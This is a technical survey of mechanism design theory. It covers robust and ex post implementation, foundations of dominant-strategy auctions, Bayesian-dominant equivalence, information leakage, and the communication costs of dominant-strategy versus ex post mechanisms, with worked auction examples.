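In *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, Ledyard (1978) found that, with private values, if honest reporting in a direct mechanism is a Bayesian equilibrium whatever the participants believe, then it is a dominant strategy. Earlier results had suggested that almost no way of making group decisions could be both efficient and safe from lies. Uncertainty about one another's types might make people easier to keep honest, since a lie then has to benefit them on average, but it doesn't help a designer who wants her mechanism to work for every belief.

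Suppose that honesty is not a best reply to some reports $r_{-i}$. A participant who is sure that the others have types $r_{-i}$ and will report them honestly will then lie. She need not be sure. If the lie gains her 3 against $r_{-i}$ and never loses her more than 10, and she thinks $r_{-i}$ has an 80 percent chance, her expected gain from lying is at least $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 10 = 0.4$.

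A designer could try to escape this result by asking people what they believe and adjusting the mechanism to their answers. *Robust mechanism design* covers this possibility. It separates what a participant wants from what she believes about the others and lets the outcome depend on both. It also lets the designer accept several outcomes in the same situation, for instance by insisting that the painting go to the bidder who values it most but not minding who pays what.

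In what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments, the designer gains nothing by asking participants about their beliefs, because any goal she can reach whatever they believe can also be reached in an ex post equilibrium. An environment is separable if each participant cares only about a common decision and a part of the outcome that concerns that participant alone, such as their own payment. The designer's goal must also fix the common decision, and what counts as acceptable for one participant must not depend on what the others get. Any social choice function meets these conditions on the goal because it prescribes a single outcome. So does a goal that fixes only the decision, if payoffs are value minus payment and the designer can set any payments.

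When the designer is free to choose the payments, the proof constructs them one participant at a time. For any fixed reports by the others, including their beliefs, the mechanism must make honesty optimal for every type of participant $i$ who is certain of those reports. The payments it charges these types therefore keep $i$ honest when the others have the preferences they report. The designer copies these payments for each combination of the others' preferences and does the same for every participant. The resulting payments depend only on participants' preferences and make honesty an ex post equilibrium.

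With private values, honesty must then be a dominant strategy, by the strong form of the revelation principle. If honesty is strictly better than any lie, it is also the only behaviour that survives when participants rule out strategies that could never be optimal. With interdependent values, ex post equilibrium does not guarantee this uniqueness, as *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) shows for a public good. Each person's value for the good is their own type plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the others' types. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium for any $\gamma$, but someone who expects the others to misreport will adjust her own report to compensate.

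Suppose there are three people, with types between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is $\frac14$. Then nobody should misreport by more than $\frac12$, whatever they expect the others to report. Knowing this, nobody should misreport by more than $\frac14$, and repeating the argument leaves only truthful reports. If $\gamma$ is $\frac12$ or more, the range of possible misreports never shrinks, and no other mechanism would do better.

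### A budget that has to balance

Two heirs must decide which of them gets a painting, and any money that one pays must go to the other. Each heir's value can be anything from 0 to 10, and the painting should go to the heir who values it more.

No ex post equilibrium achieves this. The allocation fixes each heir's payment up to a term that the heir's own report doesn't affect, so each heir must pay exactly the other's value more when winning than when losing. With values $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two payments then add up to the lower value minus the sum of a function of $w_1$ and a function of $w_2$. For the payments to add up to zero, the lower value must itself be such a sum. The lower values for the pairs (10, 10) and (4, 4) would then have the same total as those for (10, 4) and (4, 10), but the totals are 14 and 8.

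If the heirs' beliefs are known, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1979 method solves the problem. Suppose each heir thinks that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. An heir who reports $r$ leaves the painting to the other whenever the other's value is above $r$, which is worth $(100 - r^2)/20$ to the other on average. Each heir receives this amount from the other. After the two amounts are set against each other, the winner pays the loser

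$$\frac{w_{\text{win}}^2 - w_{\text{lose}}^2}{20}$$

With values of 10 and 4, the winner pays the other heir 4.20. An heir with value $w$ who reports $r$ expects $wr/10 - r^2/20$, plus an amount she can't influence, and this is highest at $r = w$. The painting goes to the heir who values it more, and no money leaves the family.

But the method depends on the beliefs being right. If an heir with a value of 10 thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, she will report 5. If the other's value is in fact 7, the painting goes to him.

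If the budget must balance, ex post equilibrium can also be a stricter requirement than robustness to beliefs. *Robust mechanism design* shows that in some such settings, a designer can reach her goal for every belief but not in any ex post equilibrium. The environment is no longer separable, because one person's payment limits what the others can pay. The proof that robustness to beliefs implies ex post equilibrium then fails, because it takes each participant's payments from a different combination of reported beliefs. The payments balance within each combination, but not necessarily when the designer puts them together.

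Weaker forms of robustness can also rule out combining efficiency with a balanced budget. Hellwig (2021) studies a public good with private values and an economy-wide shock that affects everyone's values. A generalised version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism provides the good efficiently and balances the budget. No mechanism can do both if honesty must remain optimal when the probabilities change, even if they change only within the class that the model allows.

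### Should a seller who knows less ask less?

Chung and Ely point out that it is odd to require a rule to work for all beliefs, though the requirement seems like simple caution. A designer who doesn't know something can ask about it, so the fewer assumptions she makes, the more questions she should ask. In the extreme case, participants would report everything they believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. It is therefore unclear why she should choose a mechanism that asks only about values.

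The results on separable environments don't apply to a seller who wants revenue, because her goal is not a fixed rule for who gets the painting. The mechanism that earns her the most will almost always use beliefs, as the bet with bidder 2 did.

Chung and Ely assume that the seller knows how likely each combination of values is, perhaps from earlier auctions, but not what bidders believe. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same on average whatever bidders believe. Chung and Ely look for beliefs under which no other mechanism earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction. If such beliefs exist, a seller who judges each mechanism by its worst case can do no better than that auction, which they call the maxmin foundation. The same is true of a seller who expects exactly those beliefs, which they call the Bayesian foundation.

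For the painting worth 4 or 9 to one bidder and 5 or 11 to the other, such beliefs do exist. Let a bidder 2 with a value of 11 think there is a 75 percent chance that bidder 1's value is 4, as the table implies. Let a bidder 2 with a value of 5 think the chance is 60 percent, when the table implies 50. Suppose the seller wants to sell to bidder 2 when the values are 4 and 5. If he reports 5, he pays $x$ and gets the painting when bidder 1's value is 4, and he pays $y$ without getting it when bidder 1's value is 9. He takes part with a value of 5 only if $0.6x + 0.4y \le 3$. He is not tempted to report 5 with a value of 11 only if $0.75x + 0.25y \ge 8.25$. The seller expects to collect

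$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y = \tfrac53(0.6x + 0.4y) - \tfrac23(0.75x + 0.25y) \le 5 - 5.5 = -0.5$$

So no bet makes the extra sale worthwhile. Chung and Ely's construction gives both bidders beliefs of this sort, and their theorem implies that no mechanism then earns more than 7.10. In general, each bidder believes what the seller would believe if she knew only that his value was at least as high as it is. The seller therefore considers every bidder somewhat wrong, except one with the highest possible value, but she can't exploit the error.

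The theorem requires the distribution of values to be regular. A bidder's virtual value is his value minus a deduction for the profit that a sale to him forces the seller to leave to bidders with higher values, who could pretend to be him. If bidder 2 has a value of 5 and the other bidder has a value of 4, bidder 2's virtual value is $5 - 6 \times \frac{0.3}{0.3} = -1$, so the seller prefers not to sell. The distribution is regular if a bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative, still has the highest when his own value rises. Chung and Ely show that this holds if values are positively related in a strong sense and satisfy a standard condition on how their probabilities fall off. If the bidders are also interchangeable, a rising-price auction with a well-chosen reserve is the best dominant-strategy auction. They suggest that this result may justify the widespread use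 of rising-price auctions.

Without regularity, the Bayesian foundation can fail. Suppose the painting is worth 5 or 10 to bidder 1 and 2 or 4 to bidder 2. Their values are 5 and 4 with probability $\frac16$, 5 and 2 with probability $\frac13$, and 10 and 2 with probability $\frac12$. The best dominant-strategy auction offers the painting to bidder 1 for 10 and otherwise sells it to bidder 2 for 2, which earns 6 on average. The seller would rather sell to bidder 1 for 5 whenever bidder 2's value is 4, because bidder 1's value is then certainly 5. But a bidder 2 with a value of 4 would then lose by reporting it and win by reporting 2, so he would understate it.

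Whatever bidder 2 believes, the seller can expect to earn more than 6. Suppose that with a value of 4 he sees at least a 1 in 12 chance that bidder 1's value is 10. The seller can then charge him slightly more than 2 for a promise to sell him the painting even if bidder 1's value is 10. She knows that bidder 1's value is never 10 when bidder 2's is 4. If he thinks the chance is smaller, either his beliefs differ enough from those he would hold with a value of 2 that the seller can separate the two types with a bet, or she can profit from the beliefs of the type with a value of 2. So a seller who maximises expected revenue would not choose a dominant-strategy mechanism here, whatever she thinks the bidders believe. Chung and Ely left open whether a seller who looks only at the worst case might still choose one.

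### Replies to the foundations

Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extend both foundations from auctions to other decisions with private values. Besides regularity, they need a condition called the uniform shortest-path tree. Roughly, the lies a participant is tempted to tell must follow the same pattern whatever the others' types. In an auction, a bidder is always tempted to claim a slightly lower value. The condition can fail when a participant may either buy or sell, depending on the other person's value, because she wants to understate her value if she buys and overstate it if she sells. Chen and Li show that the foundations might not exist in that case, and give a second example in which what a bidder gets by staying out of the auction depends on his type.

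*On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) finds similar foundations for ex post equilibrium when values are interdependent, provided that the interdependence is "only cardinal". Roughly, this means other people's information can change how much an object is worth to a bidder but not which of her own possible signals makes it worth more.

*(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Börgers, 2017) raises a more basic objection, which involves side bets. Suppose that three people bid for a painting in a dominant-strategy auction, and that bidders 1 and 2 disagree about what it is worth to bidder 3. The seller offers them a bet on bidder 3's report, for a small fee. The bet gives nobody a reason to report a false value. The seller earns the fee if both accept and loses nothing if either declines, so adding the bet never lowers her revenue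 and sometimes raises it. It is hard to see why she would refuse extra money that carries no risk, yet the two auctions are equally good by the worst-case criterion, because in the worst case nobody bets.

Chung and Ely can't easily reply that bidders who started from the same beliefs, and differ only because they have learned different things, would refuse such a bet, each taking the other's willingness to bet as a warning. They show that the beliefs their theorem requires often can't come from shared starting beliefs. They also defend dropping the assumption of shared starting beliefs, as one more piece of common knowledge that a cautious designer should do without. A designer who drops it should expect disagreements that she can profit from.

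Börgers and Li (2018) propose a compromise between dominance and Bayesian equilibrium, which they call strategically simple mechanisms. Participants in these mechanisms may need beliefs about what others want, but not about what others believe. Suppose a buyer names a price and a seller accepts or refuses. The seller needs no beliefs to choose the best answer, and the buyer needs only an estimate of the seller's value. A pay-your-bid auction is not strategically simple, because a bidder's best bid depends on what her rival expects her to bid.

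### Equal payoffs on average

In some settings, every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that is just as good for everyone on average, so giving up Bayesian equilibrium there loses little.

Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half their value. A bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ and then pays $v/2$, so her expected payment is $v^2/2$. In a second-price auction, she also wins with probability $v$ and then pays her rival's value, which averages $v/2$. Her expected payment is again $v^2/2$, so her expected payoff, also $v^2/2$, is the same in both auctions. But the two auctions are not outcome-equivalent, because at values of 0.8 and 0.6 the winner pays 0.40 in the first-price auction and 0.60 in the second-price auction.

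Here both auctions choose the same winner, and only the payments differ. For some other Bayesian mechanisms, the dominant-strategy counterpart must also change who wins. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, by Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, gives an example in which a regulator might license a cost-saving invention to one of two firms, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm with the higher value gets the licence, unless the values are too far apart. Then nobody gets it, because the leading firm might drive its rival out of business. Suppose the limit is 0.3. Against a rival with a value of 0.5, a firm wins with a value of 0.7 but not with 0.9, so no payments can make honesty dominant. But averaged over the rival's values, a firm with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ if $v$ is below 0.3 and with probability 0.3 otherwise.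 This probability never falls as $v$ rises, so suitable payments make honesty a Bayesian equilibrium.

The dominant-strategy counterpart gives each firm that same chance regardless of its rival's value. With suitable payments, each type of each firm expects the same payoff as before, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. But when the values are 0.9 and 0.2, the original rule always withholds the licence, while the new one gives it to the leading firm 30 percent of the time, so the new rule no longer serves the regulator's purpose.

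Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved in 2010 that every Bayesian auction of a single object with private values has such a counterpart. Gershkov and colleagues extended this in 2013 to decisions of any kind, under four conditions:

- A participant's type is a single number, and her value for each alternative rises in a straight line with it or does not depend on it.
- Payoffs are value minus payment, and participants don't mind risk.
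- Types are independent.
- Values are private.

The dominant-strategy counterpart gives every type the same expected payoff as the original and produces the same expected total surplus. To find it, Gershkov and colleagues consider all the rules that match the original's averages and choose the one whose probabilities have the smallest average square. Suppose that under this rule, a bidder's chance of winning against some rival type fell as her own value rose. Her average chance doesn't fall, so her chance against another rival type must rise. The designer could then move her chances at the two values slightly closer together against both rival types, in proportions that leave all the averages unchanged. This would reduce the average square, which is impossible because the rule already has the smallest one. So her chance against each rival type never falls as her value rises, and payments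 exist that make honesty dominant.

If no type expects to lose by taking part in the original, then no honest participant ever loses by taking part in the counterpart. But the counterpart need not give each type the same chance of each alternative as the original does. Gershkov and colleagues show that matching those chances is sometimes impossible when there are three alternatives, such as a tunnel, a bridge and neither.

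It also does not keep a budget balanced. The two heirs can get the same expected payoffs under dominant strategies if the winner pays the loser's value to an executor, who gives each heir $\frac53$ whatever their values are. With values of 10 and 9, the executor is left with 5.67, and with values of 2 and 1, he is 2.33 short. He breaks even on average, but somebody has to absorb the surplus or shortfall each time. In an earlier paper also titled *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Goeree and Kushnir (2011) suggest that the equivalence holds if the designer imposes only constraints that apply on average.

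### Where the averages stop matching

Each of the conditions matters. In the following examples, the best Bayesian mechanism outperforms every mechanism in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy or, with interdependent values, an ex post equilibrium.

| Condition that fails | Example | Best Bayesian result | Best dominant or ex post result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent types | Painting worth 4 or 9 to one bidder and 5 or 11 to the other | Revenue of 8.60 | Revenue of 7.10 |
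| Private values | Painting worth a bidder's own signal plus twice the other's, with signals of 1 or 10 | Total value of 16.875 | Total value of 16.5 |
| Single-number types | Two units, with values for a first and second unit of 1 and 1, 2 and 1, or 5 and 3 | Revenue of 4.24 | Revenue of 4.22 |

In the second example, as in the earlier one with this formula, no payments can ensure that the painting goes to the right bidder, who is the one with the lower signal. The best Bayesian rule withholds the painting if both bidders report 1 and tosses a coin if both report 10. If the reports differ, the bidder who reported 1 gets it with probability $\frac34$. Averaged over the rival's signal, each report wins with probability $\frac38$, so a bidder has no reason to lie. But a bidder who knew that her rival's signal was 1 would report 10, since she would have no chance of winning if she reported 1.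 In an ex post equilibrium, the best rule is to toss a coin every time.

The two-unit example also covers nonlinear payoffs. If the three types are the numbers 1, 2 and 5, the same payoffs fit a model with one-dimensional types in which the value of winning both units increases nonlinearly with the type. The difference in revenue is only half a percent, but the theory doesn't imply that it must be small.

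Even the revenue equality between first-price and second-price auctions depends on what bidders know. Bergemann and Morris describe a model by Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris in which values are private but each bidder also gets a rough signal of her rival's value. The two auctions then earn different revenue on average, and which one earns more varies.

### Guaranteeing revenue with little information

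A seller may know even less than Chung and Ely assumed. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, study a seller with a single object and two or more bidders, whose private values lie between 0 and 1 and are drawn independently from the same distribution. She does not know this distribution, only the expected highest value, the expected second-highest value, or both. She might have learned these from the highest bids and prices in past second-price auctions.

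A mechanism's revenue guarantee is the least it can earn on average under any distribution that fits what the seller knows. Bachrach and colleagues prove that some dominant-strategy auction has the highest guarantee of any mechanism in which bidders can be sure of avoiding a loss, for example by staying out. If the seller knows the expected second-highest value, this auction is a second-price auction without a reserve price. If she knows the expected highest value, it is a second-price auction with a random reserve price.

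Suppose the expected second-highest value is 0.36. When bidders are honest, the ordinary second-price auction earns 0.36 on average, whatever the distribution of values. No auction can guarantee more, because there is a distribution with this expected second-highest value under which even a seller who knows the distribution can earn only 0.36 on average. Suppose there are two bidders with independent values, and the chance that each value is at least $x$ is $0.2/x$ for every $x$ between 0.2 and 1, so that a value is exactly 1 with probability 0.2. Any price in that range earns 0.2 on average from a single bidder. With both bidders, the best the seller can do is charge 1 and sell whenever at least one bidder has that value, which earns $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ on average.

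A seller who knows only the expected highest value earns little without a reserve when one bidder has a high value and the others have low ones. A fixed reserve helps, but it does badly if many values lie just below it. A random reserve spreads that risk. If she also knows the expected second-highest value, the second-price auction without a reserve is best when that value is high enough relative to the expected highest value, and otherwise a random reserve is best.

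If she knows just one of the two averages, the result also holds when values are correlated in ways she doesn't know. This is compatible with the bet that earned 8.60, which requires her to know exactly how the two bidders' values are related. The equality concerns only the guarantees, and a Bayesian mechanism designed for a particular distribution may earn more under that distribution. Unlike Chung and Ely, Bachrach and colleagues compare the dominant-strategy auctions with what a seller could earn if she and the bidders all knew the distribution, so their result is about not knowing values rather than not knowing beliefs. They present the assumption that the seller knows just one or two numbers as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of real sellers.

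### When moves leak

A designer may also not know what participants can see. In online auctions, some bidders may be able to intercept others' bids, and traders on blockchains can see pending transactions and act before they go through. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, model this by letting some participants see moves that the designer meant to be simultaneous. They call an equilibrium leakage-proof if nobody uses the leaked information.

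The first-price auction can fail this test. When bidders call out their bids, for example, a bidder who learns a rival's bid in time can outbid it even if he values the painting less.

An ex post equilibrium remains an equilibrium when moves leak, as long as nobody randomizes. If each participant's move depends only on her type, seeing it reveals at most information about that type, and an ex post equilibrium strategy is best whatever the others' types are, provided they play their equilibrium strategies. A dominant strategy, however, may no longer be dominant. If bids leak in a sealed second-price auction, it becomes in effect a serial auction, and truthful bidding is no longer dominant because later bidders can react to earlier bids.

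If participants do randomize, a leaked move can reveal more than a type. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Neither player has private information, so there are no types to learn and the equilibrium is trivially ex post. But a player who sees the other's choice before making his own will always win.

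A leakage-proof equilibrium need not be ex post. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. The seller can ask the bidders one at a time at each price, so no two bidders move simultaneously and no move can leak early. With small price steps, bidders stop the auction at about half their values, as in the sealed first-price auction. At values of 0.8 and 0.6, bidder 1 buys at about 0.40. If she had known that bidder 2's value was 0.6, she would have waited until the price was just above 0.30. She would regret buying so early if she learned his value, but nothing she sees during the auction should change her plan.

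Häfner and colleagues prove that if a game gives each type the same expected payoff whatever leaks, then it also has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs, once moves that nobody makes in equilibrium are removed. A designer can therefore rely only on leakage-proof equilibria. This requirement is weaker than dominance and can allow higher revenue. For a single object, dominant-strategy auctions already earn as much as any other when types are independent. But when several identical units are for sale and bidders may want more than one, some leakage-proof auctions earn as much as the best Bayesian auction in cases where no dominant-strategy auction can.

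## What equivalence leaves out: communication and information revealed

Two mechanisms can produce the same allocation and payments but differ in how much participants must communicate and who learns what they communicate. Suppose two bidders compete for a million identical units, and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In a direct mechanism, each bidder reports a million values.

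Dobzinski and colleagues describe a much shorter procedure. The auctioneer asks bidder 1 what her 500,000th unit is worth and bidder 2 what his 500,001st is worth. There are not enough units for both, so if bidder 1's number is higher, she should get at least 500,000 units, and otherwise she should get fewer. Each comparison halves the range of possible divisions, so 20 comparisons find the best one. Two more numbers from each bidder determine the VCG payments, since bidder 1 owes the difference between what all the units would be worth to bidder 2 and what bidder 2's share is worth to him. The bidders send 44 numbers in total instead of two million. If the auctioneer refuses answers that contradict earlier ones, answering honestly is an ex post equilibrium, by the converse for pruned protocols.

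When the goods differ, reporting a value for every bundle soon becomes infeasible as the number of goods grows. Bidding on only a few bundles, as in the bundling equilibria, reduces what bidders must report but can change who gets what. Exchanging messages over several rounds may instead reach the same allocation as full reports with little communication.

### Three costs of the same rule

A rule's communication cost is the number of bits that participants must send in the worst case. Rubinstein and colleagues compare three versions of it for a social choice function $f$:

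- $CC(f)$ is the cost of the cheapest procedure that finds the outcome when everyone simply follows instructions.
- $CC^{EPIC}(f)$ is the cost of the cheapest procedure that also computes payments under which following the instructions is an ex post equilibrium.
- $CC^{DSIC}(f)$ is the cost of the cheapest procedure in which following the instructions is a dominant strategy.

A procedure with dominant strategies also has an ex post equilibrium, and any procedure with an ex post equilibrium that implements $f$ finds the outcome, so

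$$CC(f) \;\le\; CC^{EPIC}(f) \;\le\; CC^{DSIC}(f)$$

Each communication requirement is at most exponentially larger than the one before. A conversation of $c$ bits has at most $2^c - 1$ points at which someone might have to say yes or no. The participants could all start by announcing their answers at every point, and the auctioneer could work out how the conversation would have gone. Ronald Fadel and Ilya Segal showed in 2009 that adding suitable payments to a simultaneous procedure takes little extra communication. If participants may announce only plans that some type would follow, the simultaneous version has dominant strategies whenever it has an ex post equilibrium. A conversation of 30 bits therefore becomes, at worst, an announcement of about a billion bits, plus the bits needed for the payments.

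### What payments can cost

An ex post equilibrium requires extra communication only to compute the payments. The other participants follow their strategies whatever happens, so the auctioneer can use one protocol to find the outcome and another to find the payments. Fadel and Segal asked whether the second protocol could require much more communication than the first.

Rubinstein and colleagues found a case in which it is. Bob's type is a string of $n$ bits, and he doesn't care about the outcome. Alice's type consists of a number $i$ between 1 and $n$ and one of four tastes, which concern only outcomes $i$ and $i+1$. With two of the tastes, she is nearly indifferent between these outcomes, slightly preferring $i$ in one case and $i+1$ in the other. With the other two, she values outcome $i+1$ more than outcome $i$ by about $2^i$, slightly less in one case and slightly more in the other.

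If Bob's $i$th bit is 0, the rule gives the two nearly indifferent tastes different outcomes, so outcomes $i$ and $i+1$ must cost Alice almost the same. If the bit is 1, the rule gives the other two tastes different outcomes, so outcome $i+1$ must cost about $2^i$ more than outcome $i$. With the string 101, for example, the price rises by 2 between outcomes 1 and 2, stays level between 2 and 3, and rises by 8 between 3 and 4, so outcome 4 costs 10 more than outcome 1. Every other three-bit string would give a different total.

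If Bob's string has a million bits, Alice can state her type in 22 bits and Bob can then determine the outcome with one more. But the difference between the first and last prices can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ values, so one of those two prices must take at least half a million bits to state.

Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, found an exponential gap of this kind at the same time. They also showed that the gap disappears in many settings if participants are risk-neutral and the designer accepts random payments that make honesty best only on average.

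### Why conversation breaks dominance

Dominant strategies can add a second exponential increase in communication, unrelated to the size of the payments. Rubinstein and colleagues show this with an example in which Alice and Bob must split each of two lots of goods in half.

Suppose each lot has four goods. In the first lot, Alice values the pair ab at 4, cd at 1 and any other pair at 0. In the second, she values wx at 4, yz at 1 and any other pair at 0. For each of the three ways to split a lot into two pairs, Bob values one pair at 5 and the other at 0. The rule maximises total value, so it splits each lot into the two pairs Alice values, then gives Bob the one he prefers and Alice the other.

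In the low-communication procedure, Alice names the split she cares about in each lot without saying which half she prefers, and Bob picks a half. With 100 goods in each lot, this takes about 194 bits. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium because naming the wrong split earns Alice nothing in that lot and doesn't change an honest Bob's choice in the other.

Suppose Bob plans to take ab and wx if Alice names ab|cd and wx|yz, which leaves her with two halves worth 1 each. If she names ab|cd and any other split of the second lot, he plans to take cd and leave her ab, worth 4. Alice does better by lying about the second lot, so honesty is not dominant. With a single lot, honesty would be dominant, because a false split would earn Alice nothing and the true one would earn her at least 1. With two lots, Bob can reward a lie about one through his choice in the other. Dividing the lots one after the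 other doesn't make honesty dominant, since Bob can make his choice in the second depend on what Alice said about the first.

Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every procedure that uses little communication for this rule has the same weakness. While Bob has said little, all four of his possible answers are still open for most pairs of splits, one from each lot. If Alice's next message distinguished two of her types that share a split in one lot, Bob could punish one message and reward the other. For truthfulness to be dominant, types that share a split must therefore send the same message. Any two pairs of splits are linked by a third that shares one split with each, so all of these types must send the same message, and Alice cannot say anything useful until Bob has revealed almost everything about himself. With 100 goods in each lot, that takes more than $10^{27}$ bits.

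Secrecy does not solve this problem. Rubinstein and colleagues allow the mechanism to hide messages from participants, but Bob can't choose a half of Alice's split without learning what the split is. Collecting bids privately works for the serial second-price auction because bidders don't need to know anything about earlier bids.

### Ordinary auctions

Rubinstein and colleagues designed their example to produce a gap. Dobzinski and colleagues found similar gaps in two settings that researchers had considered easy. They assume that all participants see every message.

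In the sale of $m$ identical units to two bidders with falling marginal values, the search described above reaches an ex post equilibrium with communication polynomial in $\log m$. Any mechanism that finds the best allocation in dominant strategies here needs at least on the order of $m \log m$ bits, about as much as a full report.

An example with two units shows why. Suppose Alice values a first unit at 10 and a second at either 4 or 1, while Bob values a first unit at 8 and a second at either 3 or 2. Each should get one unit, and under VCG Bob pays Alice's value for a second unit. Suppose Bob's first message reveals his second value, while Alice's first message leaves both of her values open. Alice can then plan to act as if her second value were 4 if Bob reveals a 3, and as if it were 1 if he reveals a 2. If Bob's second value is 3, he would pay 4 by being honest and 1 by lying. To prevent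 this, Alice has to commit to her second value before hearing from Bob. With $m$ units, she has to commit to her value for nearly every quantity, so her first message is practically a full report.

The other setting is an auction of different goods that are gross substitutes, meaning that a price rise for one good never makes a bidder drop another. The bidders can find the best allocation in an ex post equilibrium by communicating a number of bits polynomial in the number of goods, but in dominant strategies they need exponentially many bits, even with only two bidders.

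### When two bidders are enough

Dobzinski found in 2016 that, for two bidders, any ex post mechanism that works for a rich enough range of values has a dominant-strategy version that gives the same outcomes and uses only polynomially more communication. One such range is the set of all values for which an extra good never makes a bundle worth less.

The reason is the taxation principle, by which each of two bidders faces a price list that depends only on the other's type. Dobzinski defines a mechanism's taxation complexity as the number of bits needed to identify which of the possible lists applies. He proves that in rich settings this number is not much larger than the mechanism's communication complexity, and often no larger. The bidders can therefore simultaneously announce which list each imposes on the other, and then choose from the lists they face. Each bidder sets the other's prices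 before hearing anything, so those prices cannot depend on what the other says.

The bidders may also need a rule for choosing among bundles that tie for best, and following it can take a lot of communication. Dobzinski gives a mechanism whose price lists hardly vary but whose tie-breaking alone requires exponential communication.

Gross substitutes are not a rich enough setting. Under VCG, if Alice's value function is $v$ and $M$ is the set of all goods, Bob's price for a bundle $S$ is $v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$. Different value functions therefore give different price lists, and there are so many gross substitutes functions that specifying one takes exponentially many bits. The low-communication ex post procedure finds Bob's best purchase without specifying the whole list. It can't simply be used for richer sets of values, because bidders then have more ways to deviate and truthfulness is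 no longer an equilibrium.

With three bidders, the exception no longer holds. Dobzinski and colleagues give a rule for three bidders with general values that takes $c$ bits of communication to implement in an ex post equilibrium but exponentially many bits in dominant strategies. The list one bidder faces now depends on the types of the other two, so neither of them can announce it alone.

### Settling for a good allocation

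When finding the best allocation takes too much communication, a designer may accept one that is good enough. The usual measure is again the worst-case ratio of the best possible total value to the total achieved. For identical units with falling marginal values, accepting an approximation removes nearly all of the communication problem. Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that comes within any chosen percentage of the best total, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of bidders, $\log m$ and the inverse of the permitted error.

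General values are much harder. If the bidders follow instructions, the best ratio achievable with polynomial communication is about $\sqrt{m}$. But Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication achieves a ratio better than $m^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Selling all the items as one bundle, which gives a ratio of $m$, is therefore almost the best such a mechanism can do.

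Their hard case divides the bidders into groups. Every bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles that would satisfy her. In each group, one bidder wants a special bundle that doesn't overlap with the other groups' special bundles. Almost all the other bundles overlap, so satisfying one bidder with them rules out the rest. A bidder doesn't know which bundle on her list is special, and her list is too long to send. A second round would help, because the auctioneer could name the special bundles and ask who wants them. Dobzinski and colleagues show that a dominant-strategy mechanism can make so little use of later rounds that a good one could be converted into a good single-round procedure, and no such procedure exists.

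Later rounds can still reduce communication in a dominant-strategy mechanism. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob can each win one good, from separate halves of the collection. Alice's private number determines which two goods Bob may choose between, and Bob's number determines Alice's two options. They send their numbers simultaneously and then choose. This mechanism is dominant-strategy because each person's options are fixed before either has seen the other's message. It uses on the order of $\log m$ bits, while any one-round version needs at least on the order of $m \log m$.

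Randomization also helps. Dobzinski and colleagues cite an existing mechanism that picks at random among dominant-strategy mechanisms and achieves a ratio of about $\sqrt{m}$ for general values.

### What is still open

Dobzinski and colleagues asked how closely a dominant-strategy mechanism could approximate the best allocation for gross substitutes. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows that any such mechanism with polynomial communication and no randomization has an approximation ratio that grows at least as fast as $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$, although an ex post mechanism finds the best allocation with little communication. Qiu proved the result with help from GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, which largely generated a related proof for two bidders.

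Qiu also settled the case of general values, where the best ratio is $m/\log m$ up to a constant factor. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) gives the mechanism that achieves it, which is VCG restricted to a list of allocations fixed in advance. With a single division of the goods into $k$ equal packages, as in the bundling equilibria, the worst-case ratio can be about $m/\sqrt{k}$. Qiu and Weinberg instead use a number of divisions exponential in $k$, and let each bidder receive any combination of packages from any one division. For every set of $k$ goods, some division puts them all in different packages, so the auctioneer can allocate the $k$ most important goods optimally, which gives a ratio of about $m/k$. If $k$ is about $\log m$, the number of bundles is still polynomial, and bidders can report a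 value for each one in a single round.

The table gives the best ratios for deterministic mechanisms with polynomial communication, omitting constant factors from ratios that grow with $m$. A bidder with XOS values has several lists that price each good separately, and a bundle is worth the highest total that any list gives it.

| Values | Following instructions | Ex post equilibrium | Dominant strategies |
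|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units, falling marginal values | 1 | 1 | As close to 1 as desired |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | Between $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ and $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | At most $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | Between $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ and $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ |
| General | $\sqrt{m}$ | Between $\sqrt{m}$ and $m/\log m$ | $m/\log m$ |

The largest open question is the best ex post ratio for general values. With 10,000 goods, and ignoring constant factors, it could be anywhere between 100 and about 750. Qiu notes that nobody has proved a limit on deterministic ex post mechanisms in general beyond the one that applies without incentives. A mechanism that did better than $m/\log m$ would have to be unlike the ones researchers know how to build. It could not have dominant strategies, be VCG on a fixed list of allocations, work only by asking for the values of particular bundles, or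 be computationally efficient, because any one of these features rules out a better ratio.

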